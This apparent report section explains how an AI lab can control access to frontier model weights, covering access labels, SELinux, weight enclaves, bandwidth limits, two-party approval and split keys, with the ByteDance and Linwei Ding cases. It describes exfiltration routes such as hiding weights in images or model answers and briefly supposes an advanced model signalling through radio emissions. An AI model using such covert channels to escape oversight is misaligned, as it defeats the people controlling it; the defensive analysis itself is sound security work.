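The first court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and reported in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The payment is about 6 percent of the damages ByteDance sought. ByteDance's appeal was still in progress in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

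The relevant permissions in the ByteDance case are those to stop other people's jobs and to change files those jobs depend on. ByteDance's claim was about wasted computing and research, and restricting who can read weights wouldn't have prevented any version of these events.

Slurm lets ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, but a Kubernetes role can't refer to whoever created an object, so the `job-runner` role above lets Ines delete any job in project B's namespace. An admission policy can fill this gap by writing the submitter's name on each new job, preventing anyone from changing it, and rejecting deletion requests from anyone but the submitter or the project's lead. If Tian's account is accurate, a similar rule would have kept the other intern from stopping colleagues' jobs.

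Shared files are harder to protect because a training job may load code, data and older weights from dozens of folders. Anyone who can write to one of those folders can change the result of a colleague's job without modifying the job. The example lab could make shared folders read-only for everyone except a small maintenance team. It could also record a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does) for each input and verify it before every run. Neither measure stops a person with administrator rights on the nodes, which is another reason to give those rights to few people.

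### Purpose, history and behavior after loading

For each of the five requests, the scheduler decides less than it may seem to.

| Request | What the scheduler decides | What decides access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Read for interpretability work | Whether the researcher may use the GPUs | File permissions or the service account's rights |
| Fine-tune | Whether 128 GPUs fit within the project's limits | The same, plus write access to an output folder |
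| Move to a second cluster | Whether a copying job may run | Credentials for storage on both clusters |
| Export to an evaluator | Whether a copying job may run | Read access and the network's rules on outgoing traffic |
| Delete | Slurm: nothing. Kubernetes: whether someone may delete the storage claim, which can erase the data behind it | Write permission on the folder or bucket |

A scheduler can't reliably record why someone wants to run a job. Ines can attach a note such as "purpose: safety evaluation", and an image-approval service can read a note with a ticket number, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, users write these notes themselves and Kubernetes doesn't validate them. The lab could have an admission policy look up the ticket and confirm that it names Ines, the checkpoint and an approved container image. This would show that somebody approved the job, but not what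 the job is for if the image lets Ines supply her own script.

Unix groups and Kubernetes bindings list a project's current members but also lack a record of when people joined or left. Neither supports the temporary access that Ines needs to finish her paper. The lab can approximate this by moving the old results to a separate folder with its own group and scheduling a program to remove Ines from that group on the deadline.

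Once a job has loaded the frontier checkpoint, the scheduler tracks its GPUs, memory and running time, but not whether the weights the job writes to disk are the new model or a copy of the original. If the file permissions allow it, Ines's job could save both to project B's folder, and Kubernetes or Slurm would report that the job had finished successfully.

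## Mandatory labels and enclaves that stop authorized readers from copying weights

Rules based on roles, attributes, relationships and policy code can control whether Ines may read the frontier checkpoint, but not what she does with the data afterwards. Mandatory access control helps restrict that later use by applying centrally set labels to the data and carrying them over to whatever a reader makes from it. A weight enclave, which is an isolated network segment that holds weights and runs only approved code, can also limit how fast data leaves.

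### The engineer who was allowed to open the files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software and the AI models they supported. Google restricted the most sensitive files to employees whose duties related to them, and Ding was one of those employees.

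Google also logged file transfers and ran a data loss prevention system, which watches for certain data leaving the network. Ding copied data from the source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023. The indictment says this method helped him avoid immediate detection. A tag or permission on the original file doesn't carry over to a note that contains the same text.

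Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, while Ding was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google later learned that he had spoken at an investor conference as the chief executive of a Chinese startup, and around December 29 it found the earlier uploads in his network activity history. The first was 19 months old by then.

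In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had stolen technical documents, not model weights. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that they ran to more than 2,000 pages and covered Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

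In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret convictions stood. On September 1 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

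### No reading up, no writing down

The classic rules for this problem come from military computing. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began a series of reports that modelled a secure computer mathematically. In their approach, every person, program and file has a label made up of a level and a set of categories, such as (tier 3, {pretraining}). One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories:

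(l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) if l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

Two rules then apply to a subject s and an object o:

- **No reading up:** s may read o only if label(s) ≥ label(o).
- **No writing down:** s may write to o only if label(o) ≥ label(s).

The first rule is an ordinary clearance check, and the second restricts people who have already passed it. If Ines opens the frontier checkpoint in a tier 3 session, that session can't write to a tier 2 folder, even one she owns. Neither can a malicious program she accidentally runs in that session. She can start a tier 2 session for her everyday work, but that session can't open the checkpoint.

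Ines can still copy the checkpoint to another tier 3 folder, because the labels only keep every copy where the tier 3 rules apply. On a laptop that enforced the labels, Ding's notes and PDFs would have had the same label as Google's source files, and the system would have blocked the upload to his personal account.

The two rules protect the weights' secrecy but not their integrity. Taken literally, they let a tier 1 program overwrite a tier 3 checkpoint it can't read, because they allow information to flow upward. Practical systems therefore usually let programs write only at their own level, and also apply ordinary file permissions.

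### Combining labels

Ines's fine-tuning job reads both the frontier checkpoint and project B's data, so its output needs a label that respects both. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, traces the theory for such cases to a set of axioms by the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. They require any two labels to have a least upper bound, which is the lowest label that dominates both:

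(l₁, C₁) ⊔ (l₂, C₂) = (max(l₁, l₂), C₁ ∪ C₂)

If the checkpoint is (tier 3, {pretraining}) and the data is (tier 2, {B}), the new model is (tier 3, {pretraining, B}). Only people cleared for tier 3 and both projects may read it. Attribute rules give fine-tuned models the same default, but they rely on the job to write the right tag. Here the system works out the label from what the job has read. With 3 tiers and 20 projects, there are 3 × 2²⁰, or about 3.1 million, possible labels, but nobody has to create them in advance, as they would with roles.

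If Ines keeps her clearance for project A until the deadline for her unfinished paper, she can read the project's old results, but a session that has read them can't write to project B's folder. Colleagues cleared for only one of the projects can't read anything she writes that draws on both.

In Denning's scheme, a central authority decides who may lower a label. *Decentralized information-flow control*, which researchers developed from the late 1990s, divides that power among the owners of the data. Each owner lists permitted readers, and a person must be on every owner's list to read anything made from their combined data. Owners can add readers only to their own lists. If a model was trained on data from projects A and B, project A's lead could agree to let Omar use it, but he would also need project B's agreement. This suits a lab with many projects, but owners can waive their own rules.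 For tier 3, the lab could make the security team an owner of every file, so that new readers would also need the team's approval.

### How SELinux enforces labels

Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), which the US National Security Agency released in 2000, enforces labels inside the operating system. When a program opens a file, the system applies the ordinary Unix permissions and then a central policy, and both must allow the access. An optional mode follows Bell and LaPadula's levels. More commonly, the policy lists what each type of program may do with each type of file, and the system denies everything else. The example lab's policy might include:

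```
# Training jobs may read the frontier weights
allow trainer_t frontier_weights_t:file { open read getattr };

# Training jobs may write new files of the tier 3 output type
allow trainer_t tier3_output_t:file { create open write getattr };
```

If no other rule lets `trainer_t` write to home folders or open network connections, Ines's job can do neither, even though it runs under her user ID and she owns her home folder. A working policy needs many more rules, because a training job also has to load libraries, use GPUs and communicate with other nodes. Each additional rule may give the job another way to copy the weights out.

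SELinux enforces its policy only on machines that run it. If a node without it can mount the same shared file system, a program there can read the weights regardless of the policy. Some network file systems can't store a label for each file, so every file on them gets the same label. An administrator who can load a new policy or turn off enforcement can bypass the labels.

Labels handle the five requests as follows.

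| Request | What the labels decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Read for interpretability work | A tier 3 session may read the checkpoint, and everything it saves is tier 3 | How many tier 3 copies the researcher makes |
| Fine-tune | The new model gets the combined label of the checkpoint and the data | Whether the result could safely have a lower label |
| Move to a second cluster | Allowed if the lab has cleared the cluster and the connection for tier 3 | Whether anyone deletes the source |
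| Export to an evaluator | Refused, unless somebody with authority lowers the label or clears the evaluator's server | What the evaluator does next |
| Delete | Treated as a write, so a tier 3 session may do it | Whether anybody still needs the checkpoint |

Compared with ordinary permissions, mandatory labels improve control over export the most, because a researcher who can read the checkpoint can no longer send it out on their own authority. They add little control over deletion.

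### Why labels drift upward

A label rises whenever data is combined with more sensitive material, and it does not fall automatically. Suppose a tier 2 job reads one settings file from a tier 3 folder. The job's session becomes tier 3, and so do its logs and results. A dashboard that displays those results then needs a tier 3 session, and a weekly report that quotes the dashboard becomes tier 3 as well. If a tier 2 file has a 1 percent chance each working day of being combined with tier 3 material, the chance that it is still tier 2 after 250 working days is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8 percent.

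At that point researchers need tier 3 clearance for almost everything, and the lab will probably grant it to almost everyone, so the labels would no longer separate the frontier weights from ordinary notes.

Some security models forbid changing a file's label while the file is in use, a restriction called tranquility. McLean (1987) argued that allowing no exceptions would be too confining, but also showed that allowing changes freely is dangerous. In McLean's "System Z", any request for a file lowers every label to the lowest level. The system still meets Bell and LaPadula's definition of security because, at each moment, nobody is reading a file labeled above their own level or writing to one labeled below it. A lab therefore needs separate rules for who may lower labels and when.

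The usual solution is a trusted declassifier, a small program with permission to read at a high level and write at a lower one. The example lab could have one that reads a tier 3 results file and releases a single benchmark score from 0.0 to 100.0. The score has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits. A malicious job could encode part of the checkpoint in its scores, but it would need 1.6 trillion scores to release all 2 TB.

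A declassifier for charts is much riskier, because a 1 MB image can hide nearly 1 MB of weights in small variations of color. Checking that the file is a valid image doesn't prevent this. The declassifier could instead accept the numbers behind a chart, round them, and draw the image itself. Free text is harder to restrict, and a person reviewing a report before release may not notice data hidden in its wording.

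### The confinement problem

A model has to send answers to its users, no matter how carefully the lab labels its files. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered how to stop a program from leaking a customer's private data. Even a program that can't write files could still encode the data in a bill for the service that it sends to its owner.

In lecture slides on Lampson's paper, Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, sorts the ways out as follows:

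- **Legitimate channels** are the program's declared outputs, such as the bill.
- **Storage channels** include files and network connections.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. For example, a program can signal to another by varying the load on a shared processor or the power it draws.

Labels on files and connections close storage channels, but Sandhu notes that these controls don't cover covert channels. The legitimate channel is the hardest to close for a model because people can't use the model without it. Under the label rules, every answer from the frontier model is tier 3, so an interface that sends answers to anyone with a lower clearance is a declassifier.

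A compromised inference server could hide the weights in the answers it sends. A token (a word or part of one) from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits, so leaking 2 TB would take at least 940 billion tokens. At 10,000 tokens a second, that is about three years, and much longer if the answers have to make sense. But distilling a smaller model from the answers would take far fewer of them, and no label on the weight files prevents it.

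### The weight enclaves of the SL5 draft

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture that assumes some of these leaks will go unnoticed. SL5 is the highest level on RAND's scale. The document is version 0.1, which they describe as incomplete. It comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

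The draft has two layers. An outer network, with no connection to the internet or any other outside network, supports research and internal use of the models. Inside it are weight enclaves, which contain only the systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability. The main restrictions on an enclave are:

- **Location:** Each enclave is in a single building. A lab may have several, but no network may connect them directly.
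- **Code:** Only tested and cryptographically signed programs may run. Researchers can't use interactive coding environments, where they type commands and see the results immediately.
- **Outgoing data:** Hardware limits the rate at which data can leave. Larger transfers have to go on encrypted physical media, such as drives.

The rate limit on outgoing data restricts how much can leave, whatever the data contains. A declassifier, by contrast, has to judge whether a particular file is safe to release, which may be impossible if someone has hidden data in it. The draft calls for limits that hold even when nobody detects the theft.

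This depends on weights being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge a lab needs other controls if that isn't true. They suggest ways to reduce legitimate traffic, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model outside the boundary write the code.

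The draft also addresses the administrator problem on ordinary clusters by requiring AI chips that run only signed code and prevent the host computer from reading their memory, even at an administrator's request. Chips on sale don't fully meet these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor for part of this protection. Signing individual programs also isn't enough, because an attacker might combine approved operations to extract data that none of them would release alone.

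Some measures target covert channels. The enclave's racks need shielding against radio emissions, partly because an advanced model might learn to communicate by varying them. The building needs its own power conditioning so that outsiders can't learn anything from the power lines.

### How long a theft takes

Copying S bytes over a connection of B bits per second takes 8S/B seconds. The table gives this time for the full frontier checkpoint, a copy rounded to 4 bits per weight, and a quarter of that rounded copy, the fraction RAND warns might be dangerous for some models.

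| Outgoing limit | Full checkpoint (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (500 GB) | A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5.1 years | 1.3 years | 116 days |

A limit of 1 Mbit/s looks very safe for the full checkpoint but much less safe for the smaller copies. These times assume that the thief uses the whole connection. Using only a tenth of it to avoid attention would take ten times as long.

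The same limit is more than enough for people to use the model. At 4 bytes per token, 1 Mbit/s carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or roughly 150 for each of the example lab's 200 researchers, which is faster than anyone reads. AI agents need far more. If 10,000 agents outside the enclave each receive 100 tokens a second, the connection has to carry 32 Mbit/s, at which rate someone could send out the 4-bit copy in a day and a half. Thiergart and colleagues say that a primary use for their standard is a lab close to automating AI research. The gap between the size of the weights and the volume of outputs may shrink most at such a lab.

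The draft leaves the rate as an open question. A lab could set it by deciding the minimum time that copying the weights should take. For the 4-bit copy to take at least two years, the example lab would need a limit of about 63 kbit/s, enough for about 2,000 tokens a second. A lab would still need to detect theft at any limit. At 1 Mbit/s, a thief who went unnoticed for 19 months, as Ding did, could take three full copies.

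### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic had introduced a less strict version ten months before the draft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on outbound bandwidth from the computing environments that hold the company's weights. Anthropic singled out these controls as experimental among its more than 100 new security measures. They had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why.

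The draft's limits should hold without detection, whereas Anthropic's were meant to slow a theft until someone detects it. With Anthropic's approach, the amount at risk is the rate multiplied by the time to detection. If the example lab notices unusual traffic after an hour, a thief can take 450 GB at 1 Gbit/s, which is most of a 4-bit copy. At 100 Mbit/s, the thief can take 45 GB, or 9 percent of the copy. Anthropic did not give its rates, but expected to lower them over time until stealing weights before detection became very difficult.

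The company excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of these protections, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An engineer in Ding's position, but with access to weights instead of documents, would fit that description. When Anthropic announced the new measures, it said it would keep improving its bandwidth controls and its defenses against such insiders. It added in its report that it might eventually have to restrict weights to networks with no outside connection, as the SL5 draft now proposes. The draft's acknowledgments include Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in it.

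### What interpretability researchers could still do

The ban on interactive coding would change interpretability research more than most other work. Researchers often run a few lines of code, look at what happened inside the model, and decide what to try next. With an enclave, they would have to write a complete program outside it, test it on a less sensitive model, and wait for approval before running it on the frontier checkpoint. A researcher who now tries 20 ideas a day could try only two if each approval took four hours.

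They also couldn't take most of their raw data out. Suppose the frontier model has 100 layers and produces 16,384 internal values at each layer for every token. At 2 bytes per value, that is 3.3 MB per token, so the values for a 1,000-token prompt total 3.3 GB and would take more than seven hours to send at 1 Mbit/s. If a program inside the enclave instead selects the 20 strongest patterns for each token and describes each in 8 bytes, the output for the prompt is 160 kB and takes just over a second to send.

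The lab could therefore approve a general analysis program once and let researchers control it with short settings files that name the prompts, layers and measurements. This would restore much of the speed for routine questions, such as which patterns respond to a given topic. It would help less with new methods, which need new code. The settings also have to stay simple, because researchers who can use them to express arbitrary calculations are effectively running unsigned programs again.

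Researchers could do exploratory work on tier 1 and tier 2 models and use the enclave to confirm their findings. This may be a reasonable compromise for many projects, but it would make it harder to discover problems that appear only in the most capable model, which may be the ones the lab most needs to find. The draft lists as an open question whether its checks on code are workable for interpretability.

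### Training in more than one building

If each enclave has to stay in one building, a lab can't easily spread a training run across several buildings. In a common method, each site calculates a correction to every weight, and the sites exchange these corrections after each step. At 2 bytes per weight, a full set of corrections for the frontier model is 2 TB, the same size as the checkpoint, so any limit that makes stealing the weights impractical also makes this exchange impractical.

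Drives can carry 2 TB between buildings, but a daily courier allows only one exchange a day. The sites would normally exchange corrections after every training step, which is 4,320 times a day if a step takes 20 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative example of reinforcement learning (learning from scored attempts) with one physical exchange a day. They concede that distributed training may not be feasible under their rule, and ask whether encrypted connections between distant sites could be made safe against the most capable states.

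The same rule applies to the request to move the checkpoint to a second cluster. If the clusters are in different buildings, the move takes either 185 days at 1 Mbit/s or one trip with an encrypted drive. The draft calls for two people to approve such operations.

### Smaller thefts and physical removal

A thief may need far less than the whole checkpoint. Someone who already has an earlier version needs only the differences, which may compress well. If a lab fine-tunes a published model by adding a 1 GB adapter, a thief can download the base model legally and take the adapter in 2.2 hours at 1 Mbit/s. The lab should base the limit on the smallest file that would complete a valuable model, not on its largest checkpoint.

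Keeping a model in several enclaves can also let a thief copy it faster. If four enclaves hold the same model and each has its own 1 Mbit/s connection, a thief with access to all four can take a different quarter from each and complete the 4-bit copy in 12 days. To prevent this, the lab would have to divide one bandwidth limit among all the enclaves that hold the model.

A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and a 2 TB drive fits in a pocket. The draft increases this risk by relying on physical media for large transfers, since staff will regularly have a good reason to carry such drives. Encryption protects the weights only if the courier can't get the key. The draft also bans wireless devices from the protected area, requires two authorized people to be present at all times, and puts a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance.

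Bandwidth limits would barely slow the theft of documents like those Ding took. At 5,000 characters per page, 2,000 pages of text is about 10 MB, which a thief could send out in 80 seconds at 1 Mbit/s. The draft also treats research methods and software as critical assets, and it protects them mainly by giving the outer network no outside connections.

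## Requiring two or more people to release, move or delete weights

Multi-party authorization, also called two-party control or dual authorization, allows a sensitive action only after two or more authorized people approve it. This makes the weights harder to reach, whereas a bandwidth limit slows down a thief who has already reached them. Exclusive roles in the NIST model divide a task between people in advance, but multi-party authorization applies to one request at a time. OpenAI required such approvals for weight storage in 2024, and Anthropic has published the main steps of its own version.

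### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic described its system in the same 2025 report as its limits on outgoing data. It applies to any employee who needs access to model weights. In the example lab, a request to read the frontier checkpoint for interpretability work would go like this:

1. The researcher asks an access service for permission and confirms her identity with a physical security key. A thief who has only her password can't complete this step.
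2. She writes a justification, such as "check whether the patterns from run 7 appear in the frontier model".
3. A second person approves or refuses the request when she makes it. An approval from last month doesn't count.
4. The service grants her access for a limited period.
5. The access ends automatically when that period is over.

Anthropic expected this to make a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights, and to make monitoring easier. If no employee has standing access, security staff can compare every read by a person with the list of current grants and investigate any that doesn't match.

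The idea of multi-party authorization goes back to at least 2023 at Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) lists an October 2024 plan that combined it with mandatory code review to remove lasting, high-privilege access to weights. The plan also called for research tools that work without direct access to weights. Such tools reduce the number of access requests, so approvers can examine each one more carefully.

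The 2025 report leaves out who may approve a request, whether the requester chooses that person, how long approved access lasts and how many people can request it. Much of the protection depends on these details. For example, if researchers choose their own approvers, a dishonest researcher can pick a friend. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so the controls in its report still had exceptions.

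### The odds with 50 people

Suppose the example lab follows RAND's suggestion and lets 50 people work directly with the weights. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1 percent chance of controlling each person's account, and that these chances are independent. If one account is enough to steal the weights, the attacker's chance of having what they need is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

If the theft takes two accounts, one to request and one to approve, the chance falls to

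1 − 0.99⁵⁰ − (50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹) ≈ 8.9%

Requiring a second person therefore reduces the risk by a factor of more than four. Requiring three people would reduce it to 1.4 percent. Giving fewer people access also reduces the risk. With 20 people instead of 50, the chance that the attacker controls at least one account is 18 percent, and the chance of at least two is only 1.7 percent. When the lab removes someone from the list, everyone else on it also has one fewer possible partner.

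The weakest assumption here is that accounts are compromised independently. If two researchers work through the same login server, an attacker who takes over that server gets both accounts. A malicious software update can reach all 50 laptops at once. A 3 percent chance of a flaw that exposes everyone raises the risk under two-party control from 8.9 to 11.7 percent, and adding a third approver does not reduce the risk from that flaw.

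Collusion also breaks the assumption, because a researcher who wants to sell the weights will look for a second person who might agree to help. The lab can make this harder by assigning approvers at random. If two of the 50 people are working together and one makes a request, a randomly chosen approver will be the accomplice only about 2 percent of the time.

The same problem is worse with AI agents. Two agents that run the same model can both follow the same malicious instruction, so the lab shouldn't count them as two independent parties.

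### Approvers who agree to everything

An honest approver can also let a thief in by mistake. Let *a* be the chance that an honest person approves a malicious request. The attacker then succeeds with two accounts, or with one account and a careless approver:

risk ≈ 8.9% + (a × 30.6%)

The 30.6 percent is the chance that the attacker controls exactly one account.

| How often honest people approve a malicious request | Risk of theft |
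|---|---|
| Never | 8.9% |
| 20 percent of the time | 15.1% |
| Half the time | 24.2% |
| Always | 39.5% |

In the last row, the second approval achieves nothing except a record of who gave it.

Approvers might stop questioning requests because nearly all of them are legitimate, and questioning those only delays a colleague. If each of the 50 researchers makes two requests every working day and they share the approvals equally, each person decides ten requests a week. If one request in 10,000 is malicious, an approver will see one about every 19 years.

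There is little direct evidence on how carefully people approve access to weights, and no AI company appears to have published how often its approvers refuse. The best-known case of approval fatigue concerns logins. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one. A physical security key would probably have prevented that attack, but it wouldn't stop a tired colleague from carelessly approving someone else's request. The colleague would also have less reason to be suspicious than someone asked to approve a login they didn't attempt.

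The security team can estimate *a*, the chance that an approver accepts a bad request, by sending fake requests with weak justifications. If approvers accept six out of 30, *a* is about 20 percent. The system should also record refusals so that a thief can't keep asking until someone agrees. If each approver makes a mistake 10 percent of the time, a thief who asks five of them has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

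### Custodians and approval teams

Anthropic refers only to "a second party", whereas the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires at least one custodian to take part in any dual authorization for an operation on weights. Custodians hold the highest of the draft's five personnel levels, which requires interviews with them and their references, intensive monitoring, and restrictions that continue after they leave the job.

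If 10 of the example lab's 50 people are custodians, the attacker now needs a custodian's account and any one other account. If each account still has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the attacker's chance of getting both is 3.5 percent instead of 8.9 percent. If better vetting and monitoring reduce the chance for each custodian's account to 0.2 percent, the attacker's chance falls to 0.7 percent. Thiergart and colleagues recommend requiring two people partly because they doubt that private companies can vet people well enough against the most capable states.

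The draft lets each lab decide which commands need dual authorization, with an emphasis on those that involve the most sensitive models or the keys that protect them. It also repeats NIST's advice to consider rotating the duty among people to make collusion harder, and to consider the danger of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response. Rotation is harder with ten custodians than with 50 colleagues, so a lab that relies on custodians accepts somewhat more predictable approvers in return for better vetting.

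Cloud providers sell related features, such as the multi-party approval that AWS introduced in June 2025. An administrator names a team and sets how many of its members must agree, and the members vote in a separate portal. At launch, the feature protected isolated backup vaults, so that a company could recover its data even after losing control of its main account. It didn't cover ordinary reads from a storage bucket. To require approval for everyday access to the frontier checkpoint, the example lab would have to put its own approval service in front of the storage.

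### Splitting a key among three people

An approval service is software, so its administrator may be able to skip the approval. The SL5 draft therefore offers an alternative in which the lab encrypts the checkpoint and splits the key so that no single person can decrypt it.

The standard method is threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three people can recover the key, and one person alone learns nothing about it. This works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

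Suppose the key is the number 5. (A real key is far longer.) The lab picks a random slope, say 9, and works with remainders after division by 17:

f(x) = 5 + 9x (mod 17)

The three people receive one point each:

- Ana gets f(1) = 14.
- Ben gets f(2) = 23, which leaves a remainder of 6.
- Chloe gets f(3) = 32, which leaves a remainder of 15.

If Ana and Ben combine their shares, they can subtract to find the slope, 6 − 14 = −8, which is the same as 9 when counting in remainders after division by 17. They then step back from Ana's point to x = 0 and get 14 − 9 = 5, which is the key. Ben and Chloe, or Ana and Chloe, can do the same. Ana alone knows only that the line passes through 14 at x = 1. Exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 16, and the lab picked the slope at random, so her share doesn't make any key more likely than another.

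If the decryption key is split so that two people must combine their shares to rebuild it, an administrator can't remove that requirement by changing a setting. But once they rebuild the key on a computer, anyone who controls that computer can keep a copy and decrypt the weights later without needing both people again. The lab can reduce this risk by rebuilding the key only inside tamper-resistant hardware, or by using threshold decryption, in which each person's device performs part of the calculation and no machine ever holds the full key.

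Split keys are also much better suited to an archived checkpoint that the lab opens twice a year than to the weights on inference servers. Those servers restart at all hours and need the weights each time, so gathering two people for every restart isn't practical. For daily research, an approval workflow has an advantage over split keys because it can record a reason, limit how long access lasts and refuse a particular destination, none of which a key share can do.

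The choice of threshold affects deletion too. If the shares are the only way to recover the key, destroying enough of them makes the checkpoint permanently unreadable. When any k of n people can recover the key, it takes n − k + 1 people to destroy it. With 2-of-3, either action takes two people. With 2-of-5, two people can still read the checkpoint, but it becomes unreadable only if four people destroy or lose their shares.

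### Export, movement and deletion

An approval should cover one exact action. If the approver agrees to export "the evaluation checkpoint", someone could put different files under that name before the transfer begins. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a similar danger at deployment, when an attacker could swap the tested weights for a version with hidden malicious behavior. It recommends that several people approve the model before deployment and that an independent check confirm the deployed model matches the checkpoint they authorized. The log should record who approved the deployment, what testing took place and how the model is supposed to behave.

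The example lab can apply this to all its transfers. Each request would include a checksum of the files, the destination and an expiry time, and the transfer program would check all three before copying anything. Otherwise, releasing, moving and deleting weights need different rules.

| Action | Approval | Waiting period | What one person may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export to an evaluator | Two people from outside the requesting project | One day | Stop the transfer |
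| Move to a second cluster | Two people, with somebody always on call | None | Stop the transfer |
| Delete | Two people | 30 days, during which the security team can restore the files | Lock the checkpoint so that nobody can read it |

Export is the least reversible of the three, because the lab can't retrieve a copy that somebody else has kept. Exports are rarely urgent, and waiting a day gives a third person the chance to notice a strange request.

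Moving the checkpoint leaves it under the lab's control, and a long wait for approval could leave an expensive cluster idle. But a move ends with deleting the source, so the lab should treat the deletion separately. The transfer program copies the checkpoint, verifies the copy's checksum and only then files a request to delete the source. Otherwise, a failed transfer could leave the lab with no working copy, or someone could forget to delete the source after a successful one.

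Delaying deletion protects against both mistakes and sabotage. Two people can easily agree to delete the wrong checkpoint if its name resembles that of an old one. Storing the files for another 30 days costs little compared with retraining the model, although a thief can still steal them during that time.

The same delay is harmful when the lab needs to get rid of a copy quickly. Suppose a member of the security team finds the frontier checkpoint in an open folder while an unknown machine is downloading it. If finding a second approver takes ten minutes, another 750 GB could leave at 10 gigabits per second, which is more than a complete 4-bit copy. Under the rule in the table's last column, one person can immediately lock the files by blocking the key or cutting the connection, and two people can decide later whether to destroy them. Somebody could misuse the lock to stop a training run,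 but that is much easier to undo than a deletion or a theft.

Banerjee and Aarne would also require several people to approve changes to training datasets and to the filters that remove harmful data from them. They warn that many such security measures slow work down, which discourages companies from adopting them. If the lab required two approvals for every dataset edit, its approvers would soon have so many requests that they would make careless decisions. The lab could instead let researchers edit drafts freely and require approval only when a dataset enters a tier 3 training run.

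### Changing the code that already reads the weights

Two-party control applies to employees, but programs read the weights far more often. At the example lab, inference servers load the frontier checkpoint whenever they start, and the job service opens it for every fine-tuning run, all without individual approval.

An engineer who wants the weights can therefore bypass the approval system by editing one of these programs. A few extra lines in the routine that saves checkpoints could write a second copy to an ordinary project folder. The program already has permission to read the weights, so the storage service would allow the read and the access log would look normal. So the rules for changing such code have to be about as strict as the rules for reading the weights.

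Anthropic added protections to the code repositories that concern weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need extra reviews, particular teams own the most important code, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. The company also described a build process that verifies signatures. A valid signature shows which key signed a change and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the change is safe.

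The program that runs must also come from the code that people reviewed. Google enforces this with Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the software that runs programs on Google's clusters). Before a program starts, the system checks it against a policy for that service. The policy can require that a second engineer reviewed the source code and that Google's own build service produced the program from it. Under such a policy, an engineer can't get one version reviewed and then run another from a laptop. The checks can also cover configuration files, which matters because changing an output folder in one can leak weights as effectively as changing the code. Engineers can override the check in an emergency, but the override leaves a record for others to examine.

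| What a dishonest engineer might try | What should stop it |
|---|---|
| Submit a change under a colleague's name | Signed changes, unless the engineer also has the colleague's signing key |
| Add a change without a review | Mandatory approval by the team that owns the code |
| Run a program that differs from the reviewed code | A trusted build service and a check before the program starts |
| Hide a leak in a change that looks useful | The reviewer's attention, and limits on outgoing data |

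The last row is the hardest because reviewers can get as tired as people who approve access requests, and they have more to read. Anthropic uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, and to speed up the second review of small updates to changes that people have already approved. This lets human reviewers spend more time on sensitive code. But someone could hide harmful code in a small update after approval, so the example lab should require a person to review again any update that touches code with access to tier 3 weights, however short.

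### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on May 14, 2025, put "sophisticated" insiders outside the scope of the security standard that the company was about to adopt. Previously, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". "Sophisticated" insiders include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process weights, so the standard doesn't commit Anthropic to protecting weights against dishonest people who use two-party control.

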